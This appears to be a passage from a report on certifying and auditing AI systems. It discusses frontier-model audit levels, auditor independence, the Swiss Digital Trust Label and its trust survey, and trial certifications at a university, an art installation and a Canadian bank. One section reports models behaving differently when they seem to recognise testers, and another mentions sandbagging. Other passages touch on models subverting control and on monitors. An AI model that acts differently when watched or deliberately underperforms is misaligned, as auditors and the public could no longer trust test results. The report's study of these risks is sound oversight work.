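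It is hard to decide which changes to a system should end its certificate. Developers adjust their systems all the time, so no certificate would last a week if every adjustment ended it. But if only important changes count, the developer has a reason to call each change minor. Brundage and colleagues accept that the field has no agreed threshold.

The auditor could set a limit in advance, rerunning its 200 tasks on every new version and letting the finding lapse if the model solves 13 or more. If the model's true success rate were still 3%, it would reach 13 less than 1% of the time, so false alarms would be rare. But an update that doubled the rate to 6% would reach 13 only about 42% of the time. With 1,000 tasks and a limit that gives equally few false alarms, the test would catch the doubling about 99% of the time. An automatic check takes little effort to repeat, but someone has to write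 enough tasks first and keep them secret from the developer.

Brundage and colleagues would check more often the things that change more quickly. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously. A basic scheme could leave out the continuous monitoring, require the developer to report any change to a listed condition, and mark the certificate as lapsed in a public register.

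Regular retesting is a simpler alternative. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint service from the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. If the coding assistant changed one month after a test, customers could use an untested version for two months.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, who may fear losing the next contract if they write a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. In other fields, a client typically counts as a threat to an auditor's independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15%. Because there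 are few frontier AI developers, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that auditors should take on other work.

Most of the paper's remedies come from finance. The fee can't depend on the result, the auditor can't also sell the client advice, and people who move between auditor and client have to wait before working on an audit. The paper concedes that auditors may still fear losing future work even if their fee doesn't depend on the result. At level 3 it requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company, and it calls for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding.

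An assessor that accepts no payment may still depend on the developer for access, which can make it as reluctant to offend as one that depends on fees. The non-profit Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI this month, accepts no payment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access it requests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too many.

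### Too few auditors

An audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. In his view, auditors can't check a role for which they have no counterpart (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Few organisations could assemble such a team alone, so Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to hire specialist subcontractors, or accounting firms to form consortia with AI testing groups.

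Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. Under the paper's compromise, a lead auditor can't hold shares in the audited company, but other team members can if they disclose them. A recent employee could also do a narrow technical job within a larger audit. That is reasonable while experts are scarce, but the narrow job could be the cyberattack test on which the whole finding depends, so the audit report should say who did it.

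### Models that recognise a test

In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models given the same tasks behave differently depending on the user's apparent identity. According to Krywko, the differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies. Older models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned recognising the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so the effect is harder to spot.

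A model that can recognise an auditor is a serious problem for statistical testing. If it gives no harmful answers to 299 random prompts because it has recognised an auditor, the result doesn't set an upper limit on how often it gives customers harmful answers. *Position* (2026) argues more generally that behavioural tests can't verify the safety claims governments now ask for.

Chiodo wants auditors to sample the model's behavior when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that samples of real use can't reveal problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both methods. At level 2, they would also use their access to a model's inner workings to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives test awareness as one of three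 reasons for putting outside evaluators inside the company during development.

None of this solves the problem, and Steinhardt says the field doesn't know how to. Until it does, a finding based on tests should list among its assumptions that the model behaved during testing as it does in ordinary use.

### What has happened since

The non-profit METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues later classed that review as one of the first level 1 audits. Since January, no assessor appears to have stated the level of its own assessment.

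Outside access has still grown. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding independent evaluators in frontier companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 29 September the White House released an accord in which AI companies agreed to bring in outside assessors. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified or what counts as independent, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both terms undefined.

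OpenAI has also begun to adopt safety cases, a practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated purpose. For a training run, the developer might argue that the model can't leave its test environment, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, and an auditor can challenge each one separately. A level 2 auditor would verify most or all of the argument.

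OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as in aviation will be hard. By mid-November the company had some safety case documents, since its agreement with Transluce gives the assessors access to them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards that a safety case could draw on: isolated environments during research, tests and close monitoring of a model's behaviour once staff use it, and protection against misuse after release.

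In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks differ a good deal. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI to find out whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR also recently helped stress-test OpenAI's monitors, and the two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitors. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

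Apollo's assessment is the closest to level 2. It lasts months, and OpenAI will provide training data, unreleased models and conversations with researchers. But it covers only one kind of risk, and level 2 also requires a broader look at the company. Transluce has only six weeks, as in a level 1 audit, although it can read internal evaluations and safety case documents that a level 1 auditor might never see. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access Altman promised. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

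The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish a finding that comes from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the public has no other way to learn about them. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

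## The Swiss Digital Trust Label: what users and the public take from a certificate

Few members of the public will read a developer's technical file or an assessor's findings about OpenAI. They will usually see certification, if at all, as a logo on a website or in an app. The Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark for digital services, is one such logo, and researchers have used it to measure how much a certificate changes people's trust in AI.

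The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation in Geneva, began work on the label in 2020 and launched it in January 2022. The foundation's president, Doris Leuthard, calls it a "fair-trade label for the digital age" in SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025).

### How a service earns the label

A company requests an audit of one of its services, such as a chatbot. The main auditor is SGS, a Swiss testing and certification company. According to its *Digital Trust Label Certification*, SGS quotes a fixed price, checks the service against the criteria and passes its findings to a panel of experts, who award the label if the service meets every criterion. The label is valid for three years.

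The label had 35 criteria until June 2024, when a revision added requirements for AI and raised the number to 43. SGS still advertises 35. The examples below come from the current list, in the Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024).

| Group | Criteria until June 2024 | Criteria since | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 12 | 14 | Encrypt data in transit; report leaks of personal data within 72 hours |
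| Data protection | 8 | 9 | Ask for consent separately for each purpose; give users their data within 30 days |
| Reliability | 9 | 13 | Test backups; answer complaints promptly; say where the AI may be unreliable |
| Fair user interaction | 6 | 7 | Avoid manipulative design; tell users when they are dealing with AI |

"Reliability" here mostly means that the service stays available, keeps its data and works as described. The provider must also have ways to assess its AI's accuracy and let users ask a person to review a result. But none of the 43 criteria sets a minimum accuracy, so the label, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, does not show that a system performs well.

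Users see the logo and some plain-language information about the four groups. Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Label* compares this to an organic food label combined with a table of nutrition facts. Each service also gets a certificate with a QR code that protects it against forgery.

It is unclear how many services carry the label today. By May 2022, five Swiss companies had it and fourteen more had committed to getting it that year (Zahn, 2022, *WEF 2022*). OneLog, a shared login for Swiss news sites with more than two million users, received it later (Espinosa, 2023, *The Digital Trust Label is awarded to OneLog!*). SGS names Swiss Re, Swisscom, Swiss Post, Cisco and the insurer wefox as adopters but gives no total. Swiss Re and Swisscom also helped test the criteria before the launch.

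In January 2025 the foundation handed the label over to SGS, the scheme's main auditor. SGS now runs the scheme as well, and it would lose audit fees if it made the criteria too strict for its customers. The panel of experts provides some protection against this conflict of interest if its members are independent of SGS.

### Six imaginary systems, before and after

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested the label when it still had 35 criteria. They interviewed 12 people for 60 to 90 minutes each, then surveyed a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss census by age and gender. All of them had heard of AI, but none worked with it.

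The survey described three low-stakes uses of AI (recommending music, planning a route and comparing prices) and three high-stakes uses (diagnosing an illness, choosing whom to hire and approving a loan). Each participant picked one from each set and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the label and rated both systems again, assuming both had earned it.

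| Rating | Without label | With label | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 | 0.51 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 | 0.47 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 | 0.49 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 | 0.27 |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how much they varied from person to person. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Scharowski and colleagues describe the effects as medium for high stakes and small for low stakes, but for trust the two effects are almost the same size. When compared instead with how much people's first ratings differed, all four changes are small, between 0.2 and 0.3.

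Willingness to use AI rose much more for hiring, from 36 to 64 points, than for price comparison, from 75 to 80. However, only 66 people had picked hiring, and they might differ from those who picked medical diagnosis.

The survey had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Participants read about a label designed to show trustworthiness and then answered the same questions again. Many of them could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find, which may explain part of the nine points. The foundation behind the label also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, but this is a minor concern because the sum was small and the researchers published their data.

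### Worries about data and worries about mistakes

The people interviewed worried mainly about who might steal their data, how companies stored it and whether they passed it on. The label eased these worries, and participants considered its security and data protection criteria the minimum they would expect before using AI.

The label did much less to ease worries about performance. One participant wanted to know whether an AI had been right 99% of the time or only 80%, which the label does not show. Some participants warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, 55% said the label addressed their concerns about AI, 21% said it did not, and the rest could not say.

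Participants also read the label's headings differently than its designers did. Of the 12 people interviewed, 11 found that "security" covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". One, a student of linguistics and literature, dismissed all four headings as "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah." Ten of the 12 were women and five were students, so these counts are weak evidence about the Swiss public, but they are a good reason to test a label's wording before printing it.

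### When a rise in trust is warranted

Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels are a promising way to communicate trustworthiness. They found that a label can raise trust, but whether that is good depends on which systems carry the label. The survey did not assess how good the six systems were.

Suppose ten apps suggest diagnoses from people's symptoms. Five give good advice and five give bad advice, and 10,000 people consider using each app. If a label persuades nine more people in every hundred to use an app, each labelled app gains 900 users. If the auditor tests the advice and passes only the good apps, those five gain 4,500 users in total. If the auditor checks only data protection and all ten apps pass, the five bad apps also gain 4,500. A survey like the Swiss one would find the same nine-point rise in both cases. In the second case, people would be better off without the label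 if a user of a bad app loses more than a user of a good app gains.

The outcome is even worse if providers of bad apps are more eager to apply than providers of good ones, as happened with the web privacy seal TRUSTe.

The real label gives people good grounds for trusting a service with personal data. But the survey asked how much they would trust an AI to diagnose an illness or choose whom to hire. A label mostly about data and security raised those ratings too, even though careful handling of medical records is only weak evidence that an AI will diagnose correctly.

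*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) explains why this happens. People can examine the evidence about a system or rely on a mental shortcut, such as following the opinion of an authority. They are more likely to use a shortcut when they lack the time, motivation or knowledge to examine the evidence, as most people do when they see a logo in an app. A certificate encourages people to rely on the authority behind it, which works well only if that authority has checked what matters to them.

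Under one proposal, a "warranted cue" has to be used truthfully by the developer, concern qualities that make the system trustworthy, and lead users to trust the system about as much as it deserves. Researchers can test the last condition by changing the system's quality and measuring whether people's trust changes with it.

For a label, such a test should include the audit. Researchers could submit two symptom checkers to the certification body, one right in 90% of cases and the other in 60%. They would then show each app to a separate group of people, with the label only if the app had earned it, and compare the groups' trust. If both apps pass, people have no reason to trust one more than the other. If only the better one passes, the group that sees it should report more trust. With ratings as spread out as those in the Swiss survey, a test with two groups of about 180 people would detect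 a nine-point difference roughly four times in five. Paying 360 people the three francs that each Swiss participant received would cost 1,080 francs, so a new scheme could afford to run the test before it launches.

Liao and Sundar also recommend cues that cost the developer something, such as certification by an established board, because a dishonest developer is less likely to afford them. This works only if certification costs more for a bad system than for a good one. The audit fee is much the same for both, so certification has to include a test that a bad system could pass only after expensive repairs.

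### A shortcut that people want

The British government commissioned *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (Thinks Insight & Strategy, 2024) to research how to describe AI assurance to the public. The 35 participants each joined two online focus groups, a week apart. They discussed face recognition for unlocking phones, personalised healthcare, driverless cars and AI that plans school lessons.

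They liked certification because it saved them from having to judge a product themselves. Several compared it to the British Lion mark on eggs, or to the sign that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates a firm. They did not know how the FCA assesses firms and were not very interested in finding out. For most, knowing that a product had a certificate was enough.

This makes a label useful but easy to misuse. If few people look past the logo, a warning on the certificate's second page won't protect most of them.

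The participants wanted an independent body with expertise in AI to issue the certificate, and they distrusted developers who checked their own products. In the Swiss survey, 49% thought the government should award such a label, 37% named a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. Two years later, SGS took over the label from a non-profit foundation. SGS is a third party, but the people interviewed in Switzerland wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they audit. An auditor that those companies pay for each audit does not meet that standard.

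The wording of a certificate also mattered. Participants found "safety testing" and "validation" reassuring, but "bias audit" and "conformity assessment" sounded like jargon to them. "Conformity assessment" is the official term for the checks in the EU's AI Act. Participants liked the phrase "a certified product", but they took "developed by a certified AI company" to mean that the developer would do the checking. The public may therefore misunderstand an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how a company manages AI.

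Participants needed no certificate for uses that felt safe, such as unlocking a phone, but some would not trust even a certified driverless car until many other people had used it. This can be consistent with the Swiss survey, in which the label raised trust most when the stakes were high. Labelled high-stakes systems in that survey scored 58.5 points for trust, still below the 66.7 for low-stakes systems without a label. A certificate may reassure people about AI in medicine without making them comfortable with it.

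### What users of one system look for

Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular system has several kinds of evidence besides a certificate. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, showed 32 laypeople mock-ups of AI for predicting house prices, estimating diabetes risk, driving a car and identifying birds.

Participants used stated performance, among other things. One who knew that the bird identifier was right only 85% of the time wanted to see similar birds and how the AI had labelled them. Another wanted to know which groups the diabetes model's data came from, and would have worried less if the model's typical case had been someone like them. A developer that has filled in a list like the American one for health software can answer these sensible questions.

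Less reliable evidence also influenced people. One participant said the diabetes model's accuracy appealed to the brain, whereas the record of a similar person who had developed the disease "got me in the gut". A single case shows almost nothing about how often a model is right, but it made the prediction feel believable. Explanations, like labels, can therefore raise trust without good reason.

People also want to know who is responsible if something goes wrong. One participant in the British groups was troubled that nobody seemed accountable, and another saw no way to challenge a decision. The phrase "legally compliant" reassured people partly because they took it as a sign that the law would help them.

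People's own past experience, or that of their friends, was probably the most familiar guide. People in the British groups trusted brands they knew and products that others already used. Relying on experience works for route planning, where a driver soon notices a wrong turn, but it works badly for hiring, because rejected applicants rarely find out whether the program misjudged them.

### People who did not choose the system

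A job applicant rejected by a program did not choose it and may not know the employer used it. In the market for lemons, buyers who distrust a product can refuse to pay for it, but the applicant has no such power because the employer is the buyer.

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that research on trust in AI has concentrated on the wrong people. Most people cannot assess individual AI systems, and there are too many to assess anyway. They can only trust or distrust AI as an institution, by which Knowles and Richards mean the whole arrangement of rules, auditors and penalties that governs it.

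The model comes from sociology and has three parts. People need signs that they all understand in the same way, such as the white coat by which hospital patients recognize a doctor. They need to know the rules and see that breaking them has consequences. And somebody must have the power and skill to enforce those rules. If one part fails, the others lose their value. For example, a certificate means little if everyone knows that the certification body never withdraws one.

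On this view, documents such as IBM's FactSheets are useful even if the public never reads them, because they give auditors something to check. Richards works at IBM, which may make him more inclined to see their value. But he and Knowles say that documents a company writes for its own purposes are not enough, and outside auditors need the power to act on what they find. They propose building a body of past decisions about particular systems, similar to case law, so that auditors can treat like cases alike.

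They also argue that telling the public how a model works may reduce trust, because it suggests that people have to judge the model for themselves. This argument is speculative and could become an excuse for secrecy. An applicant who wants to challenge a rejection needs to know the reasons for it, even if most applicants would never ask.

Adra-e's *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), from an EU-funded project, is more optimistic about individual choice. It suggests that self-certification could show people which applications to trust and so let those affected make an ethical choice. That may help someone choosing a music app, but it does nothing for a job applicant. Self-certification also leaves developers to judge their own products, which the British participants did not want. Knowles and Richards think large numbers of self-certifications reduce trust. The Swiss foundation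 counted more than 50 initiatives similar to its own, and one person interviewed in Switzerland complained of already having to deal with 20 organic food labels.

Knowles and Richards offer a theory without measurements of their own, but the British focus groups partly support it. Participants relied on the FCA without knowing how it works, and some called AI a "Wild West" with no controls. Participants also trusted face recognition on phones because companies such as Apple provide it, so a famous brand can evidently replace a regulator as a reason for trust.

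Their theory has a problem similar to the one with labels, because an institution can look effective without being effective, and the public's trust in it would then be unwarranted. If a certification body announces only that it withdrew two certificates in a year, readers can't tell whether it found the only two bad systems or checked only three. It should publish how many certified systems it rechecked, how it selected them and how many failed. If it rechecks 200 at random and six fail, readers can estimate that about 3% of certified systems no longer meet the criteria.

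### What to show the public

A scheme should tell the public at least what a certificate covers, when it expires, what weaknesses the assessors know about and where to complain. The Digital Trust Label already requires some of this but leaves much of the wording to the provider.

| What to show | Example for a symptom checker | What the Digital Trust Label requires |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3.2, for adults with chest or stomach pain | A description of what the service does, and a software version that users can easily find |
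| Known weaknesses | Missed 6 of 200 emergencies in people under 70, and 9 of 50 in older people | A clear statement of where the AI may be unreliable |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if an update changes the advice | The label is valid for three years |
| Complaints | Contact details for the provider and the certification body | Timely answers from the provider, and a way to resolve disputes |

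The most important of these facts have to go next to the logo, because few people will look further. For a label that mostly concerns data, "Data protection checked" would be a better name than "Digital Trust Label", because readers would be less likely to infer that someone had tested the advice. If an auditor has tested the advice, the accuracy figure should also appear there. Scharowski and colleagues similarly recommend that a label include performance figures or appear alongside them.

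A provider could satisfy a rule about known weaknesses by writing that "results may vary". Users are less likely to ignore the figures in the example. A 75-year-old with chest pain who reads that the app missed 18% of emergencies in older people, and 3% in younger ones, can see that calling a doctor would be safer. The scheme should require the same figures from every symptom checker it certifies, so that honest providers are not at a disadvantage.

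Three years is a long time for a certificate to cover software that its developer may change every month. Scharowski and colleagues report that the Swiss scheme includes two audits in that time, which helps. But the certificate should also lapse when the provider makes a change that could affect the test results, as Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier AI.

Complaints should go to the certification body as well as the provider. A provider can correct one user's diagnosis without telling anyone else. If the certification body receives 30 similar complaints, it has a reason to test the app again. The label's criteria already require providers to handle complaints, so the scheme would only need to add a second address and someone to read the complaints sent there.

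A missing label is harder to interpret because, as Scharowski and colleagues point out, users cannot tell whether a service failed its audit or never had one. The scheme could publish every failed application, but that would discourage developers who are unsure of passing, and they may have the most to learn from an audit. A reasonable compromise is to keep first attempts private and list every certificate that the body later suspends or withdraws.

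People also need to know that a label is genuine and current. Some manufacturers put the EU's CE mark on products that do not meet EU standards, and a logo on a web page is even easier to copy. An app could load its label from the certification body's server, and the body would remove the label the day the certificate lapsed.

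## What changed when draft schemes were tried on real systems

A certification body can test its criteria on a few real systems before it issues any certificates. A trial can show which questions developers misread or can't answer, and how long the others take to answer. Three trials published between 2024 and 2026 covered four systems: a document tagger, a tool for allocating housing assistance, an art installation and a program that advises bank staff.

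### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for outside assessors that they designed at Carnegie Mellon University and tried on the document tagger and the housing tool. They call it assurance rather than auditing, a distinction they take from accounting. In their usage, an audit checks whether a company's records are accurate, while assurance also examines how the company produces them. Ideally, assessors would recommend improvements after each stage of development.

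One of the procedure's four parts is a responsibility matrix. Its rows list six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the people the system affects. The columns list the stages of the system's life, from deciding whether to build it to monitoring it in use. The assessor fills in how involved each group was at each stage. If a city were building a tool to rank applicants for housing, an empty monitoring column would show that nobody planned to watch the tool after launch.

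An interview protocol supplies questions for each group and stage. Leaders have to say, for example, which alternatives to AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down. Developers explain how the model performs for different groups of people, and deployers explain how they find out whom it harms.

The assessor then grades the answers and other evidence with a maturity matrix, which gives each topic one grade for process and one for outcome. Separate grades make sense because a careful team can still build a useless tool. Each grade is lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. One topic is whether the system fits into existing work. A team that never asked how caseworkers currently allocate housing is lagging on process. If the caseworkers' current method is better than the tool in every relevant respect, the tool is lagging on outcome.

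The upper levels are harder to tell apart. On the same topic, intermediate and industry-leading teams have each worked out how the system will fit in and obtained approval for it. The only difference is that the intermediate team has "some room for improvement", so two assessors could easily disagree. The topics also carry equal weight for every system, although fairness surely matters more in allocating housing than in tagging documents.

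Finally, the assessor uses a report template to give the whole system one of four grades, in language borrowed from financial auditing. The lowest grade means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge. The others mean the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them, or meets best practice. Other schemes should copy the lowest grade, because it stops a developer from avoiding a bad result by withholding records. The assessor also recommends improvements, taken from the next level up in the maturity matrix.

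### A failed tagging tool and an unfinished housing tool

Both systems belonged to organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The document tagger was meant to speed up later processing at a private firm, which had abandoned it by the time of the trial. A public agency was still testing the housing tool. Kim and colleagues interviewed four people who had worked on the tagger and seven people at the agency, including three end-users. The interviews took one to two hours each, or 11 to 22 hours in total, not counting preparation, analysis and writing. The paper gives no cost.

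The interviews revealed problems that a test of accuracy would have missed. The firm had built the tagger partly because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the staff who were supposed to use it. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, an end-user wanted to know how the housing tool affected people but had no way to find out.

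Kim and colleagues take this as early evidence that the procedure can diagnose problems. The tagger case is fairly weak evidence, because everyone in the room already knew the project had failed, and failures are easy to explain afterwards. A harder test would be to grade ten projects at the start and see whether those with low grades fail more often.

The trials also tested only half of the procedure. Assessors are supposed to collect data, code, models and documents, but the researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation for either system. They acknowledge this and say outsiders often struggle to get such material. Their access seems to count as inadequate on the prototype's own scale.

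### What the assessors had to adapt

The researchers changed the prototype as they went along. They used the first interviews about the tagger to help design the maturity matrix, then applied the matrix to the tagger and found that the interview protocol lacked questions for certain roles and stages. They added those questions before starting on the housing tool. This is a sensible way to develop a questionnaire, but applying the matrix to the tagger was not an independent test, because the matrix was based partly on interviews about the tagger.

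Some questions were still too technical. One end-user of the housing tool doubted whether their answers had helped, and thought that people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all. The researchers didn't interview anyone in need of housing. When they spoke to less technical staff, they explained terms such as "value proposition" in the context of the project. They concluded that assessors need training in how to rephrase questions without changing their purpose.

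Other questions came too late. Three teams had worked on the housing tool, and one person found it hard to remember work from long ago. A developer could avoid much of this by recording its reasons for each decision at the time, which is a good reason to require dated records instead of relying on interviews.

Six experts in AI auditing and governance, five of them from financial or car companies, also commented on the procedure after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it comprehensive and thought professionals could learn it easily, though none had used it. Three warned that assessors might make mistakes, partly because assessors differ in skill and judgement. One found the procedure too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. The experts also wanted changes for companies that buy their models from others, such as an extra role for whoever integrates the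 model.

A lawyer at a car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Participants suggested keeping the procedure for high-risk systems, asking people fewer questions about stages they barely know, and replacing some interviews with emails. Kim and colleagues recommend assessing projects early if money is short, since stopping the tagger at the planning stage would have cost little. That is good advice for a company, but an assessor can't certify the accuracy of a system that doesn't exist yet.

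Two of the experts also wanted a continuing partnership between assessors and developers. This would help developers improve, but an assessor who recommends changes and later grades them is partly grading their own advice. PwC, an accounting firm that could gain from demand for such work, sponsors the research centre that helped fund the prototype.

### An art installation with no developers left

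*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes a first attempt to certify the emotion-reading software in the RIOT art installation. The three assessed the software using Fraunhofer's catalogue, which they also compared on paper with two others. The software failed. Autischer and two colleagues later rebuilt it and certified it themselves.

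The assessors had no proper technical file, so they gathered code, articles, videos and a TED talk about the installation and treated them as official documentation. The installation's former lead developer answered questions but had forgotten some details. Nobody had published which trained model the installation used or which emotions it was trained to recognise, so the assessors assumed both. A certificate based on those assumptions might have applied to a model that was never in the installation.

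The catalogue caused some of the trouble. It contained near-duplicate questions, spread its questions about data across several sections, and gave no guidance on how to answer. It also dealt only with documents, not directly with code, so a project with only code would be almost impossible to assess. Autischer and colleagues call the work time-consuming but don't say how many hours it took.

They proposed collecting every available document in one archive before the assessment and starting with an overview of the system's life cycle, the part of the catalogue they found most helpful. To reduce repetition, a scheme could group its questions by topic, as the public audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK do in their catalogue, but that catalogue gives assessors less step-by-step help and probably requires more expertise. TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue might have supplied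 the missing technical guidance, but the company had not published the full catalogue.

The software could not be certified for fairness without major improvements, because its documents defined neither a fairness metric nor the groups to compare. A scheme should keep such questions even though this applicant couldn't answer them. When the team later rebuilt the software, the same questions led them to discover how badly it did with older faces. Whoever runs a trial should therefore record why each answer is missing. The scheme should reword a question that applicants don't understand, but keep one that reveals they never did the test.

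On reliability, Autischer and colleagues concluded from the documents that the software performed well enough for its purpose and needed only better documentation and more robustness testing. But the version they rebuilt fell short of the minimum accuracy they then set for it. The rebuilt model may have differed from the original, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about judging performance from documents.

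### A Canadian bank's recommender

*Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) proposes that third parties certify individual systems as an interim measure while laws on AI are still being developed. Its case study is based on a pilot in the financial industry. Ashley Casovan and Var Shankar, who co-wrote the paper, used to run the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that writes certification criteria, so this is almost certainly the institute's 2023 pilot at ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta.

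The pilot had two parts, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024). The accounting firm EY assessed how the bank managed AI, using a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The institute used its own criteria to assess a single system, Next Best Conversation, which suggests what bank staff should discuss with a customer.

The institute first adapted its questions to the bank's system. The bank then sent answers and documents, and the institute asked for more where needed. The company FAIRLY AI helped with controls that needed extra expertise. After a final deadline, the institute scored the evidence and awarded a provisional certificate, as it reports in *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*.

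This pilot was an easy test. The bank was a member of the institute, which had helped it develop its responsible AI practice and chose it as an "ideal candidate" because that practice was mature. The bank also chose which system would be assessed. ION Analytics' *First independent certification of responsible AI launches* had described the pilot as covering automated lending, where a mistake could lead to someone being refused a loan, but the system in the later reports was a recommender that the participants classed as low-risk.

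The institute removed or changed about five of its roughly 100 questions. The report doesn't identify them, and the small number may reflect the size of the trial more than the quality of the questions. If a question confuses one applicant in five, a trial with a single applicant, such as a pilot at one bank, has a 20% chance of exposing it. The chance rises to 67% with five applicants and 89% with ten.

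The participants reported more trouble with wording and scope:

| Problem | Who raised it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "Organization" and "bias" were open to interpretation | EY | Training and related standards, because it was too late to change ISO/IEC 42001 |
| A firm may manage older AI well and generative AI badly | EY | Further guidance on how to assess uneven performance |
| Nobody could be sure that the list of the bank's AI models was complete | EY and the bank | Certification bodies should share ways to meet the requirement |
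| It was unclear whether the bank needed all the evidence listed | The bank | Guidance should mark items as required or optional |
| Suppliers might not agree to the controls | The bank | Canadian members of the standards committee noted the need for more work |
| Some of the institute's questions did not fit the recommender | The bank | Lower-risk systems get adjusted target scores |

The incomplete list of models is the most serious of these problems. Employees may use open-source tools that nobody reported, and suppliers may add AI to ordinary accounting software. If a company doesn't know what AI it uses, an auditor can't confirm that the company manages all of its AI. A basic scheme can avoid this problem by certifying named systems. A scheme for whole organisations should at least require the company to describe how it searched for the AI it uses.

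A trial's findings also depend on who carries it out. At the bank, the institute assessed answers to its own questions, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers conducted their own interviews. People who write a question know what they meant by it. EY and Autischer's team worked with other people's texts and complained about undefined words and missing instructions. Assessors who had no part in writing a new scheme should therefore test the draft. The Standards Council of Canada also recommends trained assessors for the next trial.

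The council stopped the institute from coaching the bank during the assessment, which made the trial more realistic. But EY helped the bank more than a certification body normally could, by working out specific controls to guide it towards compliance. If the bank could answer a question only because EY explained it, other applicants may be unable to answer it.

### Hours spent and harm avoided

None of the three trials reports what a complete assessment cost or how many hours it took. The Standards Council of Canada says that even medium-sized and large companies with mature procedures may need significant effort to prove compliance, and that the bank's biggest difficulty was finding enough people and time. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether a company with ten employees could afford to apply. Applicants could log the time they spend on each question. If one question took 40 hours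 and never affected a decision, the scheme's owner would have a good reason to cut it.

The Canadian pilot did try to measure a benefit. Before and after EY's assessment, the bank filled in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a government tool that scores an AI system's risks and the measures taken against them. The bank's score for those measures went up. The council thinks this kind of comparison could become a valuable way to test draft standards, and it takes little work. But the bank supplied the answers both times and had just spent months learning about AI controls, so a higher score was likely whether or not customers were safer. The pilot also had no similar bank fill in the tool twice without an assessment in between.

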